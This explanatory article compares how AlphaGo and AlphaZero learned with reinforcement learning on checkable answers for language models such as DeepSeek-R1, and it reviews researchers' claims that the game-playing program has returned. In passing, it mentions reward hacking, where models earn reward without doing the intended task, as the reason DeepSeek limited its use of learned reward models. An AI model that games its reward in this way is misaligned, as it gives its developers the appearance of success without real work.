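# Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers revive the game-playing program of AlphaGo and AlphaZero?

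## How did AlphaGo and AlphaZero learn to play?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. From about 2013 to 2020, a good deal of AI research, much of it at the London company DeepMind, pursued general ability by training such systems on games, first Atari video games and later Go, chess and StarCraft II. The best-known results of this game-playing research program are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and many people see this as a return to the earlier program. Whether they are right depends on how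 the earlier systems learned and what that learning required.

### States, moves and rewards

The *state* is the situation in which the system has to act. In Go, it includes the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and the recent history, because the rules forbid certain repetitions. An *action* is a choice open to the system in that state, such as placing a stone. The *policy* gives each possible action a probability. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given state. Atari games award points during play, but a board game gives only an *outcome reward* when it ends, of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss.

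An outcome reward is exact but carries very little information. Lee Sedol lost his second game against AlphaGo after 211 moves, and that result doesn't show which moves were to blame. The simplest remedy, a policy-gradient method, is to raise the probability of every move the winner made and lower that of every move the loser made. This works over very many games because good moves turn up more often on the winning side. It is slow because it also raises the probability of the winner's blunders, whereas AlphaZero learned much more from each game.

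### One turn of the loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses a single neural network. The network takes a board position s and returns a list of move probabilities p (the policy) and a number v that estimates the final result (the value function). Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

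Before each training move the system looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a form of tree search that spends its effort unevenly, going deeper where the prospects look better. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations, and at every step it takes the move with the highest sum of two quantities. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the *Nature* paper of October 2017 from which AlphaZero took its search, gave the sum as

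Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, P is the probability the network gave the move before the search (its *prior*), N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. The second quantity is a bonus for neglected moves. Take a position that the search has visited 100 times. A move with a prior of 0.40 and 60 visits has a bonus of 0.40 × 10 / 61, or about 0.07 times c. A move with a prior of 0.10 that the search has never tried has a bonus of 0.10 × 10 / 1, or 1.0 times c, so the search eventually tries it. If the results are bad, the move's average stays low and the search largely stops visiting it; if they are good, the search continues to visit it.

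When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the search includes the resulting v in the average for each move that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the game's result under the rules instead. After 800 simulations, the search converts the visit counts at the current position into a new set of move probabilities, π. The system draws its move from π, then repeats the process for the other side. It adds a little random noise to the priors so that it does not always play the same games.

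The finished game yields the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game now has two labels, the search's probabilities π and the eventual result z, and training adjusts the network to make this loss smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the forecast gets further from the game's result. If the network gave a position v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and training lowers the forecast. The second term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The third term is regularisation, a small penalty on large parameters θ that discourages overfitting. Its constant c is unrelated to the one in the search formula.

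If the network gives a move a prior of 0.10 and 400 of the 800 simulations go through it, the move's training target is 400/800, or 0.50. The gradient changes the raw score behind each move's probability in proportion to the gap between target and prediction. This move's gap is 0.40, so the gradient raises its score, and it lowers the scores of moves that got a smaller share of the visits than their priors. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the move a higher prior, and the search starts from a better guess.

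### Why the search can teach the network

The search relies on the network for its priors and evaluations, and the network then learns from the search. This is odd, because it isn't obvious where the new knowledge comes from.

The improvement comes partly from looking ahead. A position is easier to judge ten moves later, when a threatened capture has either happened or failed. The search uses the network to evaluate hundreds of these later positions and averages the results, and Silver and colleagues argued that errors in the individual evaluations tend to cancel. The rest of the improvement comes from training on z, the true result of a real game played under the rules. If the network overrates its own positions, the first term of the loss increases, and training corrects the error. Without these game results, the search could just as well amplify the network's mistakes.

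The AlphaGo Zero paper rated players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After forty days of training, the network rated 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, with no lookahead, and 5,185 when it used search for five seconds a move. The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 rated only slightly higher than the network without search, at 3,144, even though it used search and 176 graphics processors. The new network had therefore learned much of what earlier systems had to work out by searching. Search still added more than 2,000 points when training stopped, so it could still provide better moves as training targets.

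Study cards on AlphaGo published by the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) describe the whole point of the training as distilling the tree search into the model. This provides much more information than the policy-gradient method, which has only one result to share among all the moves of a 200-move game. Distillation provides a separate training target for each of the 200 moves, which is a full ranking of the available moves by a search that is stronger than the network.

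### From human games to none

AlphaGo, the first of these programs, started by learning from human games. Its developers trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it by the policy-gradient method. They trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner of games the policy played against itself. During a match, the tree search used both networks and also played quick games to the end (*rollouts*) to get a second estimate of each position. The version that played Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, had larger networks, and its value network had learned from fast games AlphaGo played against itself. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo won the March 2016 match in Seoul 4–1.

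Its most famous moment came in the second game, when AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the right side of the board at move 37. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line, higher than convention recommends. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Google's post after the match, reproduced on the website History of Information, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

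That figure came from AlphaGo's network trained on expert human play. AlphaGo played the move despite its very low probability because of the search and value estimates. This is an extreme example of how search can turn a low prior into a high visit count.

It is not entirely clear how much the move decided the game. The match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls it the apparent turning point, and Hassabis calls it decisive. But *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a University at Buffalo page, cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and notes that he was short of time in the last quarter of the game. AlphaGo's own evaluations reportedly showed it steadily ahead during that phase. The move's improbability doesn't measure its strength either. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game,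 the only game he won.

Fan Hui, quoted by the Barbican Centre, credited move 37 to a style free of the tradition and teaching of human play. That description fits AlphaGo's successors better than AlphaGo itself, which began by imitating human players. Move 37 is therefore evidence that a system can go beyond its human examples, but not that it can learn without them.

AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started from random play and saw only the stones on the board. It dropped the rollouts used by earlier versions and merged their two networks into one. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the system "becomes its own teacher". In about three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol in Seoul, under the time limits of that match. It ran on four of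 Google's specialised chips, while the older version used 48.

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues tested the value of human data by training an identical network to predict the moves in a large archive of human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. This is a cleaner result than the often-cited 89–11 win of a larger AlphaGo Zero over AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm and started from human games, but it also kept handcrafted input features and rollouts, so the score cannot isolate the effect of the human games. Without human games, AlphaGo Zero still found many of the standard corner sequences of human Go, and later came to prefer some that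 nobody had known. It was quite late to learn the ladder, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn almost at once.

### One algorithm, then no rulebook

Two months later, AlphaZero removed most of what was particular to Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. Chess lacks this symmetry, and AlphaZero did not use it in any game. It learned each game with the same settings, apart from the amount of exploration noise. The final training runs took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, but they used 5,000 chips solely to generate games, 44 million of them for chess. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, the shogi engine Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Stockfish examined 70 million positions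 a second and AlphaZero 80 thousand, a difference that reflects how selective a well-trained policy makes the search.

AlphaZero was general in the sense that the same learning procedure worked for both Go and chess. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game cannot play another well. Nothing the system had learned about Go helped it with chess, which was a serious limit for research that hoped to reach general ability.

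AlphaZero's other limit was that its search needs the rules of the game to work out exactly what position follows from each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) observed in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that this kept such planners out of robotics, industrial control and other areas where nobody has a perfect simulator. Their system, MuZero, learns a model to search in. One part turns observations into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward after a hypothetical action, and a third predicts a policy and a value from the internal state. The internal state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, policy and value, so it does not have to resemble the board.

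MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games, outscoring the previous best system in 42 of them. To test whether search was what taught the network, the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with one that uses no search on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The system learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score, and they conjectured that search gives the stronger learning signal. During play, longer searches kept improving MuZero's results at Go, but in Atari the benefit was small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the trained policy did well with only one. The researchers suggested that inaccuracies in the learned model might explain the difference, and that the policy had by then absorbed the benefits of search.

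### What the loop relied on

Four conditions made all of this possible: exact rules, a cheap simulator, an opponent always at hand, and a short list of legal moves.

The exact rules gave every finished game an indisputable result, so z was always correct. The search also used the rules to determine which positions could follow from a given one. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists this knowledge among the things that would need replacing for the system to learn a different game. Simulating a Go move takes very little computation, which made it practical to play so many games. AlphaZero's 800 simulations for a chess move took about 40 milliseconds, most of it presumably spent on the neural network. Laboratory experiments and conversations with customers can't be run nearly this quickly.

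In self-play, the system trained against copies of itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. This kept the games close enough to be instructive, from the first random moves up to superhuman play, without anyone having to design a curriculum. Self-play works most directly in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole board. MuZero's method did not cover poker, where players hide their cards, and DeepMind's AlphaStar needed a league of opponents for StarCraft II.

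Each game had few enough possible moves for the network to give every one a probability at each step. Go has 362, counting the pass. AlphaZero encoded chess with 4,672 moves and shogi with 11,259, and it set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, which left only a small fraction of the moves in most chess and shogi positions. With 800 simulations, a search can look at each plausible move several times.

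MuZero relaxed the first two conditions but did not remove them. It could search without being given the rules, but it still needed the real game for practice and rewards, and its record Atari scores took 20 billion frames of play.

By the early 2020s the field had turned to language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of human writing. Reinforcement learning was still used, but in a smaller role, mostly to tune trained models towards the answers that human raters preferred.

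## How does training a language model on checkable answers work?

To tune a language model towards human preferences, developers usually train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict how people would rate an answer. A reward model suits a request to explain opportunity cost, because no program can compute whether an explanation is clear. It isn't needed for a request to add up the prime numbers below 20, because a program can check that the answer is 77. Both examples come from *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models after pretraining. *Verifiable-reward training* is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and the program that decides whether an answer earns the reward is the *checker*. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name coined by a group that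 included Lambert.

### From a question to a reward

Training normally starts from a *base model*, a language model pretrained on text, with no reinforcement learning yet. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the question and everything written so far.

The model writes several responses to each question, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ. Each response consists of a *chain of thought*, the intermediate text in which the model works on the problem, followed by a final answer. For mathematics, the prompt usually asks for the final answer in a box, so that a simple pattern match can extract it for comparison with a stored reference answer. For programming, the checker runs the code against a set of unit tests. A correct answer earns 1 and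 a wrong one earns 0, though some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. A policy-gradient step then makes the successful responses more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely, and the updated model answers the next batch of questions.

The checker scores only the final answer. A text that reaches the correct answer, 77, through two errors that cancel out gets a reward of 1, while a text whose reasoning is flawless until a slip in the last addition gets 0.

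The quantity that training tries to increase is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(q, o) ], with q drawn from the question set and o from π(· | q)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, q is a question, o is a sampled text, π is the policy and r is the checker's verdict. When r is 0 or 1, J is the average probability of a correct answer in a single attempt. The same quantity measured on test questions is called pass@1.

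The checker is an ordinary program, so training can't work out how a small change in the text would change the verdict. The policy gradient avoids this problem, because it only needs to know how the parameters affect the probability of the text:

∇J = E[ r(q, o) · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model already computes. With rewards of 0 and 1, correct texts get a weight of 1 and wrong texts a weight of 0, so the formula trains the model to imitate its own correct texts. STaR, a 2022 method that Lambert counts among the forerunners, did roughly this by fine-tuning a model on its own chains of thought that had led to correct answers.

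Using the raw rewards is wasteful, because a correct answer to an easy question counts as much as one to a hard question, and wrong answers have no effect. The standard fix is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the model's average reward on that question. This doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to one, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero. It also makes the gradient estimate much less noisy and gives wrong answers a negative weight.

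### Grading on a curve

One way to obtain a baseline is to train a value function, as the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) does. For a language model, the value function is typically another network about as large as the policy, which is expensive. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the baseline. The weight of each text, its *advantage*, is

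A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8, or 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer were correct, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

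Every token in a text receives the text's advantage, so a false start that the model later corrected gets +1.73, the same as the step that corrected it. Training on many groups of answers corrects for this, as training on many games does for the winner's blunders in Go. A token that makes no difference to success appears in both right and wrong answers, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out over many groups.

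GRPO adds two safeguards. The first limits how much the model is rewarded for changing a token's probability. The answers come from a slightly older snapshot of the model, so the objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability in the snapshot. It stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The second safeguard is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Neither is essential in its original form. DeepSeek later set ε to 10 in one run because tighter limits cut off learning for many tokens. This let a token's probability rise elevenfold before the limit applied. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the drift penalty.

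If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, which is 1 or 0 respectively. The numerator and the standard deviation are then both zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage in such a group 0. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. With either method, the question contributes nothing to what the model learns about solving problems.

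A model often fails every attempt at a hard question. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, sixteen attempts will all fail about 85% of the time. The learning signal is strongest at intermediate difficulty. With eight answers, the sizes of the advantages add up to 8 when half the answers are correct, 6.9 when two are, 5.3 when one is, and 0 when none is. In self-play, an opponent of equal strength automatically keeps the games near intermediate difficulty, but in training on checkable answers, someone has to choose suitable questions.

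### The first public cases

OpenAI announced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and the model's results kept improving with more training and more time per question. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. It reached 93% when OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem and picked among them with a learned scoring function.

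OpenAI's o1 announcement doesn't specify the algorithm, the reward, the training questions or the starting model. OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's chains of thought and withheld the raw versions, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to keep the option of monitoring them. Lambert classes o1 as trained with verifiable rewards, but the announcement doesn't mention a checker.

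DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a much fuller account of its training. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. For R1-Zero, they applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

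The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they couldn't check them reliably. The reward was the checker's verdict plus an equally weighted reward for format, which the model earned by putting its reasoning inside designated tags. The signal was therefore slightly more than a single 0 or 1, and a group of answers that were all wrong could still teach the model to format its text. Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model for these questions because they had found such models vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns the reward without doing the intended task.

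R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The run took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. The researchers estimated its cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding the pretraining of the base model. Lambert describes this kind of training as hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few questions, but R1-Zero made only 1.6 passes, so heavy repetition is not essential.

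R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model hardly used "wait" early on, then used it much more after step 8,000. Part of the late improvement came from raising the limit on answer length. The researchers doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy rose sharply afterwards. Researchers still disagree about whether the training created these habits or brought out something the base model could already do.

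R1-Zero was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the same base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero generated the reasoning, the researchers kept the correct and readable texts, and human annotators and another language model rewrote them in a more natural style.
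2. GRPO with rule-based rewards, including one for staying in a single language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning texts. The model from the previous stage generated these, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.
4. GRPO again, with checkers for reasoning questions and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The fourth stage ran for 1,700 steps but used preference rewards only in the last 400, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that learned rewards were workable at that point only because the earlier stages had already made the reasoning robust.

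| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
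| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

The finished R1 was far better than R1-Zero at programming contests and at following instructions, but worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. Imitating a few thousand reworked texts from R1-Zero took the base model to 59.0% on the AIME before its own reinforcement learning had begun (stage 1 column). Once reinforcement learning had found this style of reasoning, a model could learn much of it by imitation.

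These scores, from 2024 and January 2025, show what the method achieved when it first appeared, not what current models can do. OpenAI has since marked o1 as deprecated.

### What developers publish now

Lambert describes reinforcement learning as an essential part of frontier training. He says the core step for a reasoning model is either a large reinforcement learning run or fine-tuning on the outputs of another model that has already been through one. In his table of 26 notable technical reports from 2025, developers released the weights of 24 models but the training data of only ten, and for two of those ten they released most of the data rather than all of it. DeepSeek kept its data private. Lambert judges that Olmo 3 Think has the most complete public record. Its developers published checkpoints and data for every stage, including a final run of nearly four weeks on 220 processors.

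Researchers still use the basic recipe. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), published in October, uses GRPO with outcome rewards alone as its baseline. Its own method, which also uses agreement among the sampled answers, scored 6.0 points higher on average across five mathematics tests (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6). The models tested have 1.5 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than R1, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. For those systems, there is much better evidence for the general description (pretraining, then a great deal of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks) than for any particular algorithm, reward or mix of questions.

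### The two updates side by side

| | AlphaZero | GRPO with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A model pretrained on human text |
| Lookahead during training | 800 simulations per move | None |
| What the policy learns from | The search's probabilities π for every move | Its own sampled text, weighted by the advantage A |
| Push on the score of an option with probability p | π − p | A(1 − p) if the model chose it, −Ap if it did not |
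| Value function | Learned, and used throughout the search | None; the group average serves as the baseline |
| Use of the final result | Trains the value function | Sets the weight of every token |

The fourth row shows the difference most clearly. In the earlier AlphaZero example, a move with a probability of 0.10 got a push of +0.40 because the search had looked into that particular move. When a language model chooses a token to which it gave a probability of 0.10, the push depends on whether the whole text is correct, with no separate evaluation of the token. If two of eight answers are correct, the push is 1.73 × 0.90, or +1.56, when the token is in a correct answer, and −0.58 × 0.90, or −0.52, when it is in a wrong one.

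Reinforcement learning researchers call AlphaZero's search a policy improvement operator, though it improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that each AlphaZero game supplies many search targets for the policy but only one independent result for the value function, which can slow learning. In verifiable-reward training, the policy itself has to learn from a similarly scarce signal. R1-Zero wrote about as many answers (5.3 million) as AlphaGo Zero played games in its first three days (4.9 million). AlphaGo Zero's games provided roughly a billion positions, each with a full set of target probabilities, while R1-Zero's answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, provided one reward each.

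GRPO omits a value function partly to save computation, but Guo and colleagues also doubted that one would work. A value function for text would have to predict from half an answer whether the finished answer would be right, and a long chain of thought may later contradict its earlier steps. They compared GRPO with PPO, which has a value function, on a mathematics benchmark, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse at the default setting of λ, a parameter that controls how much the method relies on the value function's forecasts rather than actual results. It came close to GRPO only with λ set to 1, where it learns from the actual result and uses the value function only as a baseline. The comparison covered one benchmark and one fairly small model, and other developers do use PPO with checkable rewards. DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero-style tree search but could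 not get it to work at scale.

Each attempt gives so little information that the method can only work if the model is already quite good. In Go, even two players who place stones at random produce a winner, so a program trained like AlphaZero can learn from its first game. A language model with random parameters would answer every competition problem with gibberish, so every group would consist entirely of failures and training would never start. Pretraining on human text makes the first successes possible. Guo and colleagues report that their early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters never produced meaningful gains on the AIME, and that attempts with 32 billion and more did. Size isn't the whole explanation, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after similar training, against 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned on instructions.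 What the model learned beforehand seems to matter at least as much as its size.

Among the earlier systems, the closest match is therefore the original AlphaGo, which also started from human examples and then improved by policy gradient.

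## Who says the game-playing program has returned, and what do they claim?

Several of the people who talk of a return built the earlier systems. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the connection in 2023, more than a year before OpenAI announced o1. He described Gemini, the language model that Google was then developing, as a way to combine AlphaGo's methods with the abilities of large language models. Those methods included imitation, policy gradients, self-play and tree search, and his remark doesn't make clear which he meant. Others have been more specific about what they think came back, but they disagree.

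### Trial and error as a source of data

Ioannis Antonoglou was a founding engineer at DeepMind, worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and later co-founded Reflection AI, a company that develops AI agents. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, he argues that language models improve predictably with more text, but that good human text will run out, while a system that learns by trial and error makes its own data. AlphaZero reliably got stronger when its developers gave it bigger networks and more games, and Antonoglou wants language models to improve as reliably with more computing power.

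He thinks the part of AlphaZero that carries over is the cycle in which search makes a policy stronger and the policy then learns to imitate the stronger player. In his general version, any computation that produces something better to copy can take the place of search. He suggests that a reward model, or the language model's own feedback on its output, could replace the value network. This is weaker than AlphaZero's method, because real results correct a model's judgment of its own work only if a checker supplies them.

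Antonoglou uses "reinforcement learning" to mean anything that learns through trial and error. By that definition, R1's training is clearly a return to the earlier program, but that program had hardly gone away. He points out that researchers developed PPO on Atari games and simulated control tasks, and that OpenAI then used it to tune ChatGPT to human preferences. So an algorithm's origin in game research is weak evidence that the program has returned.

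Antonoglou also acknowledges that agents built on language models are less reliable than AlphaGo Master, which was unbeaten online. The agents do something amazing once every two attempts, or once every ten, and he calls this gap in reliability the new open question. His co-founder Misha Laskin describes a similar gap in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. Laskin says the large laboratories have pursued breadth, and he thinks someone still has to solve depth.

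In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, posted on X that "move 37" was the word of the day. He defined it as the moment when a system trained by reinforcement learning finds an action that is new, surprising and brilliant even to human experts. He added that only large-scale reinforcement learning can produce such moments and that imitating experts cannot. AlphaGo's move 37 supports this only in part, since AlphaGo's training began with imitating experts.

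### The era of experience

The most ambitious claim comes from David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) divide recent AI research into three periods. In the "era of simulation", systems such as AlphaZero mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward, but the approach never extended to open-ended problems. In the "era of human data", language models handled open-ended problems but lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Silver and Sutton expect an "era of experience" to combine both strengths, with agents that learn mostly from data they generate by acting.

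Silver and Sutton give two reasons why human data limits what AI systems can achieve. High-quality text that can still improve a strong model is nearly used up, and new theorems or technologies lie outside any existing text. They see a similar limit in human ratings, because a system can't discover a better strategy if its raters fail to appreciate it. They argue that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago by theology. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent would have to do the same.

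Silver and Sutton frame much of this as an argument against imitation alone, and it is a strong one. It is weaker against imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which is how AlphaGo learned before it played move 37.

Silver and Sutton name AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 as early signs of the new period. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs, trained on about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. But Silver and Sutton also say that training a model's reasoning to reach answers set by human experts, as STaR does, belongs to the era of human data. R1's mathematics rewards also depend on matching a stored answer. The two cases are easier to tell apart by the kind of answer than by who wrote it down. The primes below 20 add up to 77 whoever prepares the answer key, while a rating of an essay depends on the rater.

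The experience that Silver and Sutton have in mind goes far beyond competition problems. Their agents would

- learn from a continuous stream of events over months or years;
- act on computers and in the physical world;
- earn *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences of their actions, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results;
- plan with a learned model of what their actions will cause.

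The reward in training on checkable answers is grounded in a narrow sense, but the training consists of separate questions, each ending when the answer is checked. Silver and Sutton also want to bring back value functions, which came to seem unnecessary when models were tuned on human ratings. GRPO also leaves them out. By Silver and Sutton's standard, R1 is a small first step.

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue this idea. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, he had also played a central role in building Gemini, so he knew language models first-hand. In a *Wired* interview, quoted in Portuguese in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an amazing shortcut, and self-learning systems to a renewable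 source. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) names AlphaZero's self-play as the project's main reference.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. In September it added six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors through Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The funding and hires show that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works, since the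 company operates in secrecy and raised the money without an established product.

### Should learning start from a language model?

In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton went further than the essay he wrote with Silver and called language models the wrong place to start. He thinks intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next word isn't one because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, a model has no standard for the right thing to say, so its training can't count as prior knowledge of anything. Patel, a podcaster, gave the usual reply that pretraining lets a model get some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes, but Sutton didn't accept it.

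Sutton made a large exception for mathematics, though. When Patel raised the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. His objection therefore has little force in the fields where developers rely most on answer checkers. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix* makes the same point about his more recent criticism of synthetic data.

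Sutton also conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He guessed that researchers become psychologically attached to it. He made the same argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, writing that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. AlphaZero is one of his best examples, and he credits its improvement over AlphaGo to dropping human knowledge.

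But even a random player wins some games of Go and can learn from them, while random attempts at olympiad problems don't produce such wins. The history of Go shows that a system can outgrow human examples when it can start learning without them, which may not be possible in every field.

Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Sutton admires AlphaZero, but its search depended on a perfect simulator, so on this view its method could not be copied exactly in the real world.

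Karpathy, by contrast, called the years of reinforcement learning on games a misstep, which OpenAI also made early on, in Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*. His own project there, part of Universe, trained agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He said it came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward. Agents that use computers work better now because developers build them on language models, which already represent much of what the agent needs to know. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for what evolution builds into an animal before it starts to learn.

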